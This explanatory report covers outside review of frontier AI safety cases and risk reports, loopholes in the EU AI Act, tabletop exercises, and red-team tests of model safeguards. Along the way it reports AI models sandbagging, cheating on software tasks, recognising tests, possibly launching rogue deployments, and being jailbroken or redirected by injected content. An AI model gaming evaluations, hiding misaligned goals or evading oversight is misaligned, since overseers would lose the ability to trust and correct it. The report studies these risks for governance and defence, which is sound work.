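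This is a strong objection to the premise as DeepMind worded it. It is somewhat weaker against a claim limited to scheming, because CrowdStrike's staff caused the harm by mistake. A saboteur would have to know which change would do the damage and get it past the checks, and might have to avoid suspicion beforehand. Even so, it isn't obvious that this would take the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers' other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls below their own $1 billion threshold.

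DeepMind said it supported the premise with threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found neither. The closest thing they found was a short paragraph arguing that oversight of employees had historically prevented all but the most skilled from sabotaging a company.

For the second premise, DeepMind relied on tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had mostly failed. The reviewers asked whether those results would be more likely if the model lacked the dangerous ability than if it had it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model without dangerous stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time. A model that could be stealthy in real use might also fail, because the tests differ from real work or because it is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). If such a model failed 60% of the time, a reader who was 50% confident beforehand that the model lacked the ability should become only about 61% confident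 after seeing it fail.

The narrower claim that the model can't reliably do the test tasks themselves is easier to support. If a model that could do them would fail only 20% of the time, the same results would raise a reader's confidence in that claim from 50% to about 83%.

Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades rather than numbers like these, since any estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. The grades for situational awareness followed the same pattern. The two graders found that grading made them think harder about the evidence, though the grades themselves were of little direct use.

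**Writing counter-cases.** Finally, the reviewers wrote three structured arguments against relying on the safety case. First, they argued that the tests were narrow and did not rule out sandbagging. Second, they challenged the comparison between AI and employees, because AI systems work faster, can all make the same mistake at once and may produce more than people can check. Third, they argued that testing a product is never enough to justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about how the company develops and manages it. This last objection would apply to many safety cases besides DeepMind's.

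The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people defending their own work. They also applied the standards for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended if the case was only research. Their findings therefore show that the argument was incomplete, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They called the case unusually explicit compared with most public safety justifications, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

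It is also unclear how much the long process added. Many of the problems had come up when the reviewers first read the paper individually, and the later work mostly developed them. The team wrote that with closer contact it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. Instead it responded once to a finished paper, and DeepMind had no further round in which to correct or defend the case. DeepMind had meant the case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but the review came out about eleven months after the case.

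### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has been able to question a developer while its report was still a draft. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged this risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy and published it together with METR's review and an internal one.

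For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted draft of the risk report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its alignment tests and written answers to questions. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misaligned behaviour in its chain of thought. Such penalties would make a harmless-looking chain of thought weaker evidence of harmless intentions.

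Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the chain of thought was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the public text could not have discovered the mistake.

METR still depended on Anthropic for much of its information. It tried to check the company's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the newer model's increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms.

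The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion but was uncertain about one of the four claims behind it, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise some test scenarios as artificial. METR also doubted how much the tests would catch because it had seen the model misbehave. For instance, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's own sets of long software tasks.

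Anthropic's private answers could make METR more or less worried. For example, the company disclosed that its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of such sabotage than reported. METR became slightly less concerned about the model's capabilities but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments.

In another case, Anthropic used an automated scan to look for training environments that might reward power-seeking. METR initially rated the lack of information about the scan as a significant issue, then downgraded it to minor after Anthropic shared more results. Anthropic also said that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those. Readers cannot examine all the evidence that persuaded METR to change its rating.

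| METR review | Risk assessed | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | Change in METR's list of issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that it is very low | From 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9, including some new ones |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that it is very low but not negligible | 2 significant and 6 minor removed |
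| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or less capable Anthropic models | Agreed that it is very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate | 1 significant and 1 minor removed |

These counts are a poor measure of how much safer Anthropic's practices became. An issue could disappear because Anthropic supplied better evidence, but also because it clarified or narrowed a claim.

### Reviewing redactions

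A reviewer who has seen the full report can also tell the public whether the developer was justified in withholding parts of it. METR judges redactions on four criteria:

- **Scope:** what kind of material the developer removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons given publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions reasonably weigh the developer's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency.
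- **Materiality:** whether the missing text bears on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic removed details of how it trained its models and how successive models differed. It marked each cut where it occurred, and METR could confirm this, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact. METR considered the redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarize the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. In response, Anthropic stated in the public version that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective compute.

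The March 2026 report had five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property, though METR found that one of those passages was only commercially sensitive. For the fifth, Anthropic cited public safety, and METR thought Anthropic should have cited operational security as well. METR accepted all five redactions but noted that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside.

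This kind of review covers only what a developer cuts from a report, so it misses anything the developer never included. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the answers it gave in private. The gap was larger in May, because Anthropic did not ask for comment on specific redactions but relied heavily on an internal survey, tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see. METR saw some of this evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

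### A true conclusion with inadequate evidence

The May review examined the risk that AI could take over research and development and speed it up enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate AI research work, and AI research was a good early indicator for other fields. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, since the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests.

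The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) mainly criticizes this question because the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous answer of "Unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low.

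The survey had other problems too. Employees read in its opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five employees originally gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them for clarification. METR had no reason to think that the company put strong pressure on them, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR's earlier experiments had also made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their own work.

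Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, so the correct result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR had discussed the same survey in March and had written that all five changed their answers. It missed the error in that review despite considerable inside access, and the error came to light only in later correspondence.

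METR also objected to the reasoning. It argued that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI that did all the engineering, experiments and analysis could greatly accelerate research even if people still chose the direction. It also said Anthropic had given no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

Yet METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of anyone using it to automate a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

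An argument is sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. It can therefore be unsound even if its premises and conclusion are all true. In its ratings, for example, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the overall risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether this limit on the model's capabilities was sufficient grounds for considering the risk low.

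A true conclusion is reassuring about the current model, but the quality of the argument matters for the next release decision. Anthropic did not have months of public use to learn from when it decided to release Opus 4.6, and it won't have them before it releases a more capable model either. If Anthropic asked the same survey question about a model with a 45% chance of crossing the threshold, every employee could again answer "Unlikely".

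METR's severity ratings partly obscure how little the survey established. METR reserves "critical" for issues that make it significantly disagree with the report's conclusion. In May it rated no issue critical because other evidence had already convinced it of that conclusion, although it said that some issues might otherwise have earned the rating.

METR published a review of the original report and an updated review that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. Anthropic would acknowledge the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Neither correction would make the survey a better test of the model, and METR advised readers to use the original review. It recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an option for very low probabilities, along with other indicators of AI progress.

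Anthropic published its next report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and rated automated research "low" with less conviction than before, because its best tests no longer distinguished between more and less capable models. METR reviewed sections of the report in October and November. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

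### When the outsider writes the assessment

In all these reviews, the developer had already chosen the claim, the threats to consider and most of the evidence. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR chose the question and wrote the assessment itself. It asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

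Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full chains of thought, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this information with its own tests and public sources to write a private report for each company. After the companies decided which confidential information METR could disclose, it wrote a public report covering all four. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, since a company may use a model internally long before releasing it.

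METR organised the evidence by means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards). It judged that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR assessed agents at all four companies together and did not rank them.

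METR had more editorial independence in the pilot than in the earlier reviews, but was still far from fully independent. Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May reviews, although METR could say publicly that a review was under way. The companies in the pilot had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

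However, each company could withdraw without any public announcement before it approved the use of its confidential information. A company that disliked what METR was finding could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. This removed some interesting details that supported METR's main points.

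METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses free model access from them and needs their cooperation to do this work. It acknowledged that this dependence affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers can reasonably take them as its own judgment, but the absence of a criticism doesn't show that METR found nothing to criticise.

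Redactions had more serious consequences in METR's next investigation of this kind, published on 5 November 2026. Over about 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

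Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this time METR said Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. These redactions were clearly material, unlike most of those METR had accepted in the earlier reports. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

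## Searching rules for loopholes and rehearsing their use

Red-teaming a rule means looking for ways a company could obey every word and still defeat the rule's purpose. Doing this requires only the rule's text and some idea of what companies want, so outsiders can do it before the rule takes effect.

### Lawful ways around the EU AI Act

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, searched the EU's AI Act in this way. They were looking for "avoision", an existing legal term for conduct on the line between avoiding a law, which is legal, and evading it, which is not. A strategy had to meet three conditions to make their list:

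- It complies with the letter of the Act.
- It runs contrary to the Act's intent.
- It makes economic sense, for example because it costs less than compliance.

Companies have a motive to look for loopholes, because both complying with the rules and openly breaking them can be expensive. Estimates of the cost of compliance run as high as €400,000 for some systems, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue.

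Yew and colleagues sort the strategies into three tiers, according to how much of the Act the company escapes. In the first, the company puts its product outside the Act's scope. The Act covers "machine-based" systems that operate with some autonomy, so a company might add what Yew and colleagues call a human veneer. For example, a model recommends refusing a loan, an employee clicks to confirm, and the company argues that the system is not autonomous. The applicant may be no safer, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice. Similarly, when the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create mutations, which gave them crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover.

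The Act seems to cover a system that only advises an employee who makes the final decision, because its definition of an AI system lists "recommendations" among the possible outputs, alongside decisions. The loophole is stronger if both the model and the employee are outside the EU. The company could then say that only a human decision, not the output of an AI system, had entered the EU.

The second tier concerns exemptions. The Act exempts AI developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and this exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research. A company could label a project as research and skip the requirements, knowing that some of the resulting data or models would probably leak into its products. Japan's whaling programme similarly killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from international hunting rules.

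In the third tier, the company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a lighter category. The heaviest duties fall on the "provider", usually the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. A customer who changes the system's intended purpose can become the provider instead, which gives developers an incentive to describe their products narrowly. A developer might sell a chatbot as a study aid, expect schools to use it to mark exams, and leave the schools with the duties for a high-risk system.

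Yew and colleagues illustrate this tier with a 2001 Chrysler model. In their account, Chrysler designed it so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck, which faced looser requirements. Light trucks also faced an import tax, so the company imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats to make them trucks again. This account probably merges two cases. Ford is the company known for removing seats from imported vans, and a US appeals court ruled in 2019 that Ford owed the higher duty.

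A reviewer can't be sure that a strategy meets the first condition, because a court may rule against it years later. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that courts had not yet interpreted the Act and might make some of their strategies implausible. They also mention defendants in US patent cases who tried to pass off commercial work as experimental use and lost.

The third condition needs more arithmetic than they give it. A company that hired ten people at €50,000 a year to approve a model's recommendations, purely to escape the Act, would spend €500,000 a year to avoid a cost estimated at no more than €400,000. The veneer saves money only if the company needs those employees anyway or can manage with very few.

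Other strategies in the third tier apply equally well to the thresholds in company frameworks. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer could train a large model and use it to produce a smaller one that falls below the threshold but performs nearly as well. It could also choose benchmarks on which its model looks unimpressive, or train the model to underperform on them unless the prompt contains a password.

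### What the EU changed

Yew and colleagues recommend a remedy for each tier. Lawmakers should clarify that the rules still cover systems with human or software veneers. Technical standards should specify what a company must release to qualify for the open-source exemption, and how to count computing operations when training is spread over many machines. The EU should also consider requiring independent risk assessments, because companies largely assess themselves.

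The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. A provider that judges its own system not to be high-risk must still register it in an EU database, but with less detail than before. The provider must also document its reasoning before release, and national authorities can ask to see that documentation. These records can help investigators, but they are not the independent assessment that Yew and colleagues wanted.

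AI built into a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a safety component. Whether it is one now depends on whether its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or better performance don't count as safety components. This change may encourage manufacturers to describe borderline features narrowly, as conveniences.

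Another change makes it harder for a company to gain by splitting its business. The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems built on a general-purpose model even when the model and the system come from different companies in the same group. Previously, it supervised them only when both came from the same provider.

The standards that Yew and colleagues hoped would close loopholes are late, and the EU cited the delay as one reason for amending the AI Act. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems have moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products have moved to August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", but she objects that the Act still demands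 too much of high-risk systems, not that companies can escape it.

### When the enforcer is the adversary

Yew and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to red-team a law, Chilson's *Red Teaming AI Legislation* (2024). It examined SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models that the governor later vetoed. Chilson, a lawyer who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, openly opposed the bill. He focused on the opposite failure, in which an official stretches a law to pursue a company that followed the required procedures.

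In his main scenario, set in 2030, a security company sends out a faulty update after a code-checking tool built on another company's AI model misses the error. The damage comes to $400 million, below the bill's $500 million threshold for critical harm. An ambitious prosecutor goes after the AI developer because it is rich and famous. The prosecutor points out that the bill also covers other grave harms of "comparable severity", and presents the damage itself as evidence that the developer did not take reasonable care. The developer might settle even if it expected to win, because a trial is expensive.

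In a second scenario, an official who wants to slow AI opens an investigation as soon as a developer submits its safety protocol, and perhaps gets a court to halt development until the investigation ends. Chilson also mentions, but does not develop, a scenario in which an auditor obeys the letter of the law while keeping the client happy.

His scenarios give the prosecutor every advantage and leave out the judge. He concedes that the bill's final wording, which refers to a duty of care, might keep developers from being held responsible for every bad outcome. But the exercise shows a difficulty in drafting rules. A broad word such as "reasonable" makes it harder for a company to comply on a technicality, but it also gives an official more room to stretch the law. A precise number limits the official, but it also shows the company exactly how far it can go without breaking the rule.

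### Redrafting a clause

The same kind of search works on a company's framework. Take an invented clause that resembles many real ones:

> The company will implement appropriate safeguards before deployment of any model that its evaluations show has reached the High threshold.

Almost every part of it offers a way out.

| Words | How the company could comply and defeat the purpose |
|---|---|
| "The company" | A subsidiary or partner releases the model. |
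| "implement" | The company switches on a filter that nobody has tested. |
| "appropriate" | It decides that a warning in the terms of use is enough. |
| "before deployment" | It gives the model to all its staff, or to selected customers as a "preview", and says this isn't deployment. Or it removes the safeguards a week after release. |
| "any model" | It tests one version, then releases another with more training or better tools. |
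| "its evaluations show" | It tests late or badly, so the evaluations never show anything. |

A tighter version might read:

> No company in the group will let anyone, including its own staff and automated agents, use a model until tests of that version, with the tools those users will have, show that it is below the High threshold. If the tests do not show this, the company must, before allowing use, have working safeguards that demonstrably and sufficiently reduce the risk of the harms listed in this framework, taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse and attempts to get round the safeguards. It will keep them in place for as long as anyone can use the model. The company will repeat the tests after any change that could make the model more capable. Until the tests are complete, only named testers may use the model, and only for testing.

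The most important change is to the burden of proof. A doubtful result now triggers the safeguards, whereas the first version let the company go ahead. The wording on misuse follows the Digital Omnibus, which bans AI systems that foreseeably generate sexual images of people without their consent unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The Omnibus gives examples of such safeguards, but the test is whether they work and match the state of the art. A rule written this way should stay effective longer than one that prescribes a particular filter.

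The new clause still has gaps. If a company alone decides what "sufficiently" means, it keeps much of its old discretion. The last sentence also exempts research, so a company could name five thousand employees as testers. Limiting testers to fifty would close that gap but could keep out a specialist team that the company urgently needs. Each repair makes the rule longer and less suited to situations its drafters did not foresee. Yew and colleagues add that some loopholes are worth leaving open because they lead to useful innovation.

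### How many loopholes a search misses

Nobody can usually say how many loopholes a search has missed, because nobody has a complete list. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* by using rules with known loopholes. They took 32 real regulations that authorities had later patched, removed the patches and simulated each one. One language model proposed strategies and another worked out the results. Training rewarded the first model for strategies that scored better within the rules, but nobody told it to look for loopholes.

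On average, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real patches had closed, and 91% of the strategies it found matched one of them. The same model without this training found 54% with the same number of attempts, so repeated attempts accounted for much of the success. Another language model judged which strategies matched, and its judgments agreed with human ones on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

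These figures may overstate how well the search would work on a new rule, since the models' training data could have described some of the old loopholes. The search still missed about four in ten, so a reviewer who finds no loophole has some evidence that a rule is sound, but far from proof. When Liu and colleagues added a patch for each successful strategy, the model moved on to subtler ones.

A search also can't show how often companies will use the loopholes it finds. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act because the law was so new, so they turned to precedents involving whales and seeds. Those precedents show that people do exploit such gaps, but not how often, because nobody collected the cases in which a company saw a gap and left it alone. Measuring the rate would require observing companies under rules already in force.

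### Tabletop exercises

People searching for loopholes usually imagine one company studying a fixed text, which leaves out rivals' reactions, late information and disagreements among officials about what is happening. Tabletop exercises include some of these by having participants play companies or governments while a facilitator presents a developing scenario. For example, three teams could each run a company with a clause like OpenAI's on competitors' releases, and the exercise might show whether one reckless release would lead all three to lower their standards.

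Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running AI exercises, began in 2018 as a free-form role-play and became a more structured game in 2019. Players represent governments and AI developers racing to build radically transformative AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), written after 30 game events, describes the game's purposes as exploring plausible futures, identifying critical decisions and educating the players. Those aims are broader than testing a particular rule, so the game is more useful for suggesting which situations a framework should cover than for checking whether its wording has loopholes.

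A more recent series of exercises came closer to testing how governments would cope. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of the Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The government then lost its leverage over the first developer.

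The officials had no equivalent of the thresholds in company frameworks. Without an agreed point at which AI-enabled attacks became a national crisis, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also depended on what the developer chose to tell them about the model's risks. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance, independent technical expertise and established channels for getting information from developers.

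Some of these findings depend more on the scenario than others. The organisers had made the state a backer of the developer and given it no trustworthy way to evaluate the model, so players predictably asked for independent expertise. The lost time is more informative because it came from how the players behaved. But the players were officials acting as ministers, with no voters or markets to answer to, and all three groups faced the same scenario. The exercises therefore show that a capable group can lose time in this way, but they don't show how likely a real Cabinet is to do so.

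Repeating an exercise helps separate common reactions from the influence of one forceful player. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of a RAND scenario in which players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Four runs are still far too few to estimate how often players would make a particular mistake.

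Language models make rehearsals much easier to repeat. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, a 2026 study, uses a model instead of human players to test the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. The model played four roles, from senior executive to the person responsible for a system, and applied the guide to two AI systems used in lending. It was given three hard cases, including one in which there was an apparent disparity in loans to a protected group and nobody was clearly accountable for the disparity. The model responded five times to each of the 24 combinations of role, system and case, for a total of 120 responses. Such a simulation can reveal instructions that are hard to apply, but differences between the five responses to a combination measure how much the model varies, not how much real managers would disagree.

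## Red-teaming the safeguards that frameworks rely on

Even a clause without loopholes depends on safeguards that work. When a company releases a model that has crossed one of the company's thresholds, it claims that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. A red team tests this claim by trying to cause the failure the safeguards are meant to prevent, such as the model giving usable help with a biological weapon.

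If a company promised that no user could get such an answer, one successful attack proves it wrong, but most promises are weaker. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which they could do even if a few determined experts got through. To judge whether such safeguards are sufficient, a reviewer needs a measurable limit to compare the results with, and none of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had set one.

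### How a test's design limits its conclusions

In the summer of 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of reusable ways past the safeguards of Gemini and Grok, and none past those of Claude or GPT-5.6 Sol. How reassuring the Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol results are depends on how FAR.AI set up the test.

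The team posed as a chatbot user seeking instructions for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, or cyber attacks. It prepared 72 harmful requests for each of the five domains and combined 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 different attacks. It did not test agents that can use tools, so a company whose framework covers autonomous hacking would learn little from a good result.

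Timm and colleagues counted only universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that get harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in a domain. An attack that worked on 53 of the 72 requests, one short of the cut-off, would not count. This test is reasonable for finding attacks that criminals could reuse, but it is too lenient for checking a promise that nobody will get help with a biological weapon, since an attacker may need only a few answers.

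Three automated graders, all built on a small OpenAI model, classified the attempts as successes or failures. FAR.AI's own red-teamers checked the graders against 600 responses they had labelled by hand. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the graders missed successes at the same rate for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the requests to reach a measured 75%. In biology, where the graders missed 33%, even an attack that always worked would score only 67% and not be counted. The miss rate must vary between attacks, because the same graders found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in an older model, Grok 4.3. But they may have missed some in the models where they found none. The graders also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the successes they counted may not have helped an attacker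 much.

The testers' skill made a large difference. A program generated 1,000 of the attacks by combining techniques at random, and 63 of these (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5. One experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500, and 385 of those (77%) were universal jailbreaks against the same model. Against Gemini, the share was 1.8% for the random attacks and 46% for the expert's. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to a particular model, so a skilled attacker who did would probably do better.

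The time it takes to break a safeguard also matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested, but that the effort required varied widely. On one model, they needed 10 minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse, using an attack that was already public. On another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack.

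Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six early exercises in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and found that crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on each task. That would have been enough time to find the weakness in AISI's first model, but probably not the one in its second.

AISI's comparison covers only two systems, and biology is among the best-defended areas. Its testers often found the same model's safeguards much easier to bypass on other subjects, and basic, widely available attacks still worked against some recent systems. A company can't use good results in biology as evidence for the cybersecurity part of its framework.

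When a test ends because an expert has got through the safeguards, the result measures how much effort that took. FAR.AI fixed the number of attacks in advance, so its result is a count of the attacks that succeeded. The result is harder to interpret when a team finds nothing before its access runs out. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to assess Astra before its release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had.

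Giving outside testers longer access does not guarantee strong safeguards. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed the longest continuous access that companies had given outside testers before a release. It was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. A later xAI model, Grok 4.5, did worst in FAR.AI's test.

Testers also need the right version of the model. They want one that doesn't refuse when they measure what the model can do, but they need the released product with every filter switched on when they test the safeguards. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The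 result is therefore evidence about whether the models have crossed a capability threshold, but it doesn't show that the released versions would carry out such an attack for a customer.

FAR.AI attacked the released models through their ordinary APIs. Testers who work before a release may instead have an early snapshot of the model, as Apollo Research did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The developer may fix a weakness in the snapshot before release, or introduce a new one after the testers have finished.

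### A competition with 1.8 million attempts

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public red-teaming competition, sponsored by AISI and by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models for $171,800 in prizes. The models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 invented workplaces, each with rules for the agent to follow. In one example, a participant got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated graders first judged each claimed success, and experts from AISI could decide appeals.

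Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The failure rate depends on what one divides by:

| Unit | Share in which the safeguards failed |
|---|---|
| Attempts | about 3.4% |
| Sessions between a participant and a model | 12.7% |
| Kinds of violation the organisers were looking for, for each model | 100% |

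A company could truthfully quote the lowest figure, and a critic could truthfully quote the highest. For harms that add up, such as petty fraud, the rate per attempt helps predict the total. For a harm that a framework promises to prevent altogether, the most important result is in the last row, which shows that every model eventually committed every kind of violation.

Attacks placed in material an agent was reading, such as web pages or emails, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in chat. FAR.AI tested only direct messages, so a model that withstood its tests could still be vulnerable when working as an agent.

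The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. With one try, the attacks produced between 20% and 60% of the violations, depending on the model. With ten tries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures measure how often known attacks work on other models and in other situations, not how hard it is to find a new one.

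More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. AISI compared the models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from the competition, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A framework therefore can't rely on safeguards improving as models become more capable.

The competition is weaker evidence about the severe harms that company frameworks focus on. Its violations ranged from leaking private data to reproducing copyrighted text, and a developer may protect far more heavily against biological weapons than against these. The models tested also date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced them.

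### What a clean result can show

If a red team makes 300 attempts and the safeguard holds every time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance *p* of getting through. The probability of a clean run is then (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.01. If the true rate were higher, a clean run this long would happen less than 5% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

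The true rate may be much lower than 1%, or even zero. But if it is 1%, a second test of 300 attempts would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of producing at least one failure, even though the safeguard passed the first. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure. That is a lot for a human team but not for an attacker using a program, and FAR.AI itself sent several hundred thousand prompts.

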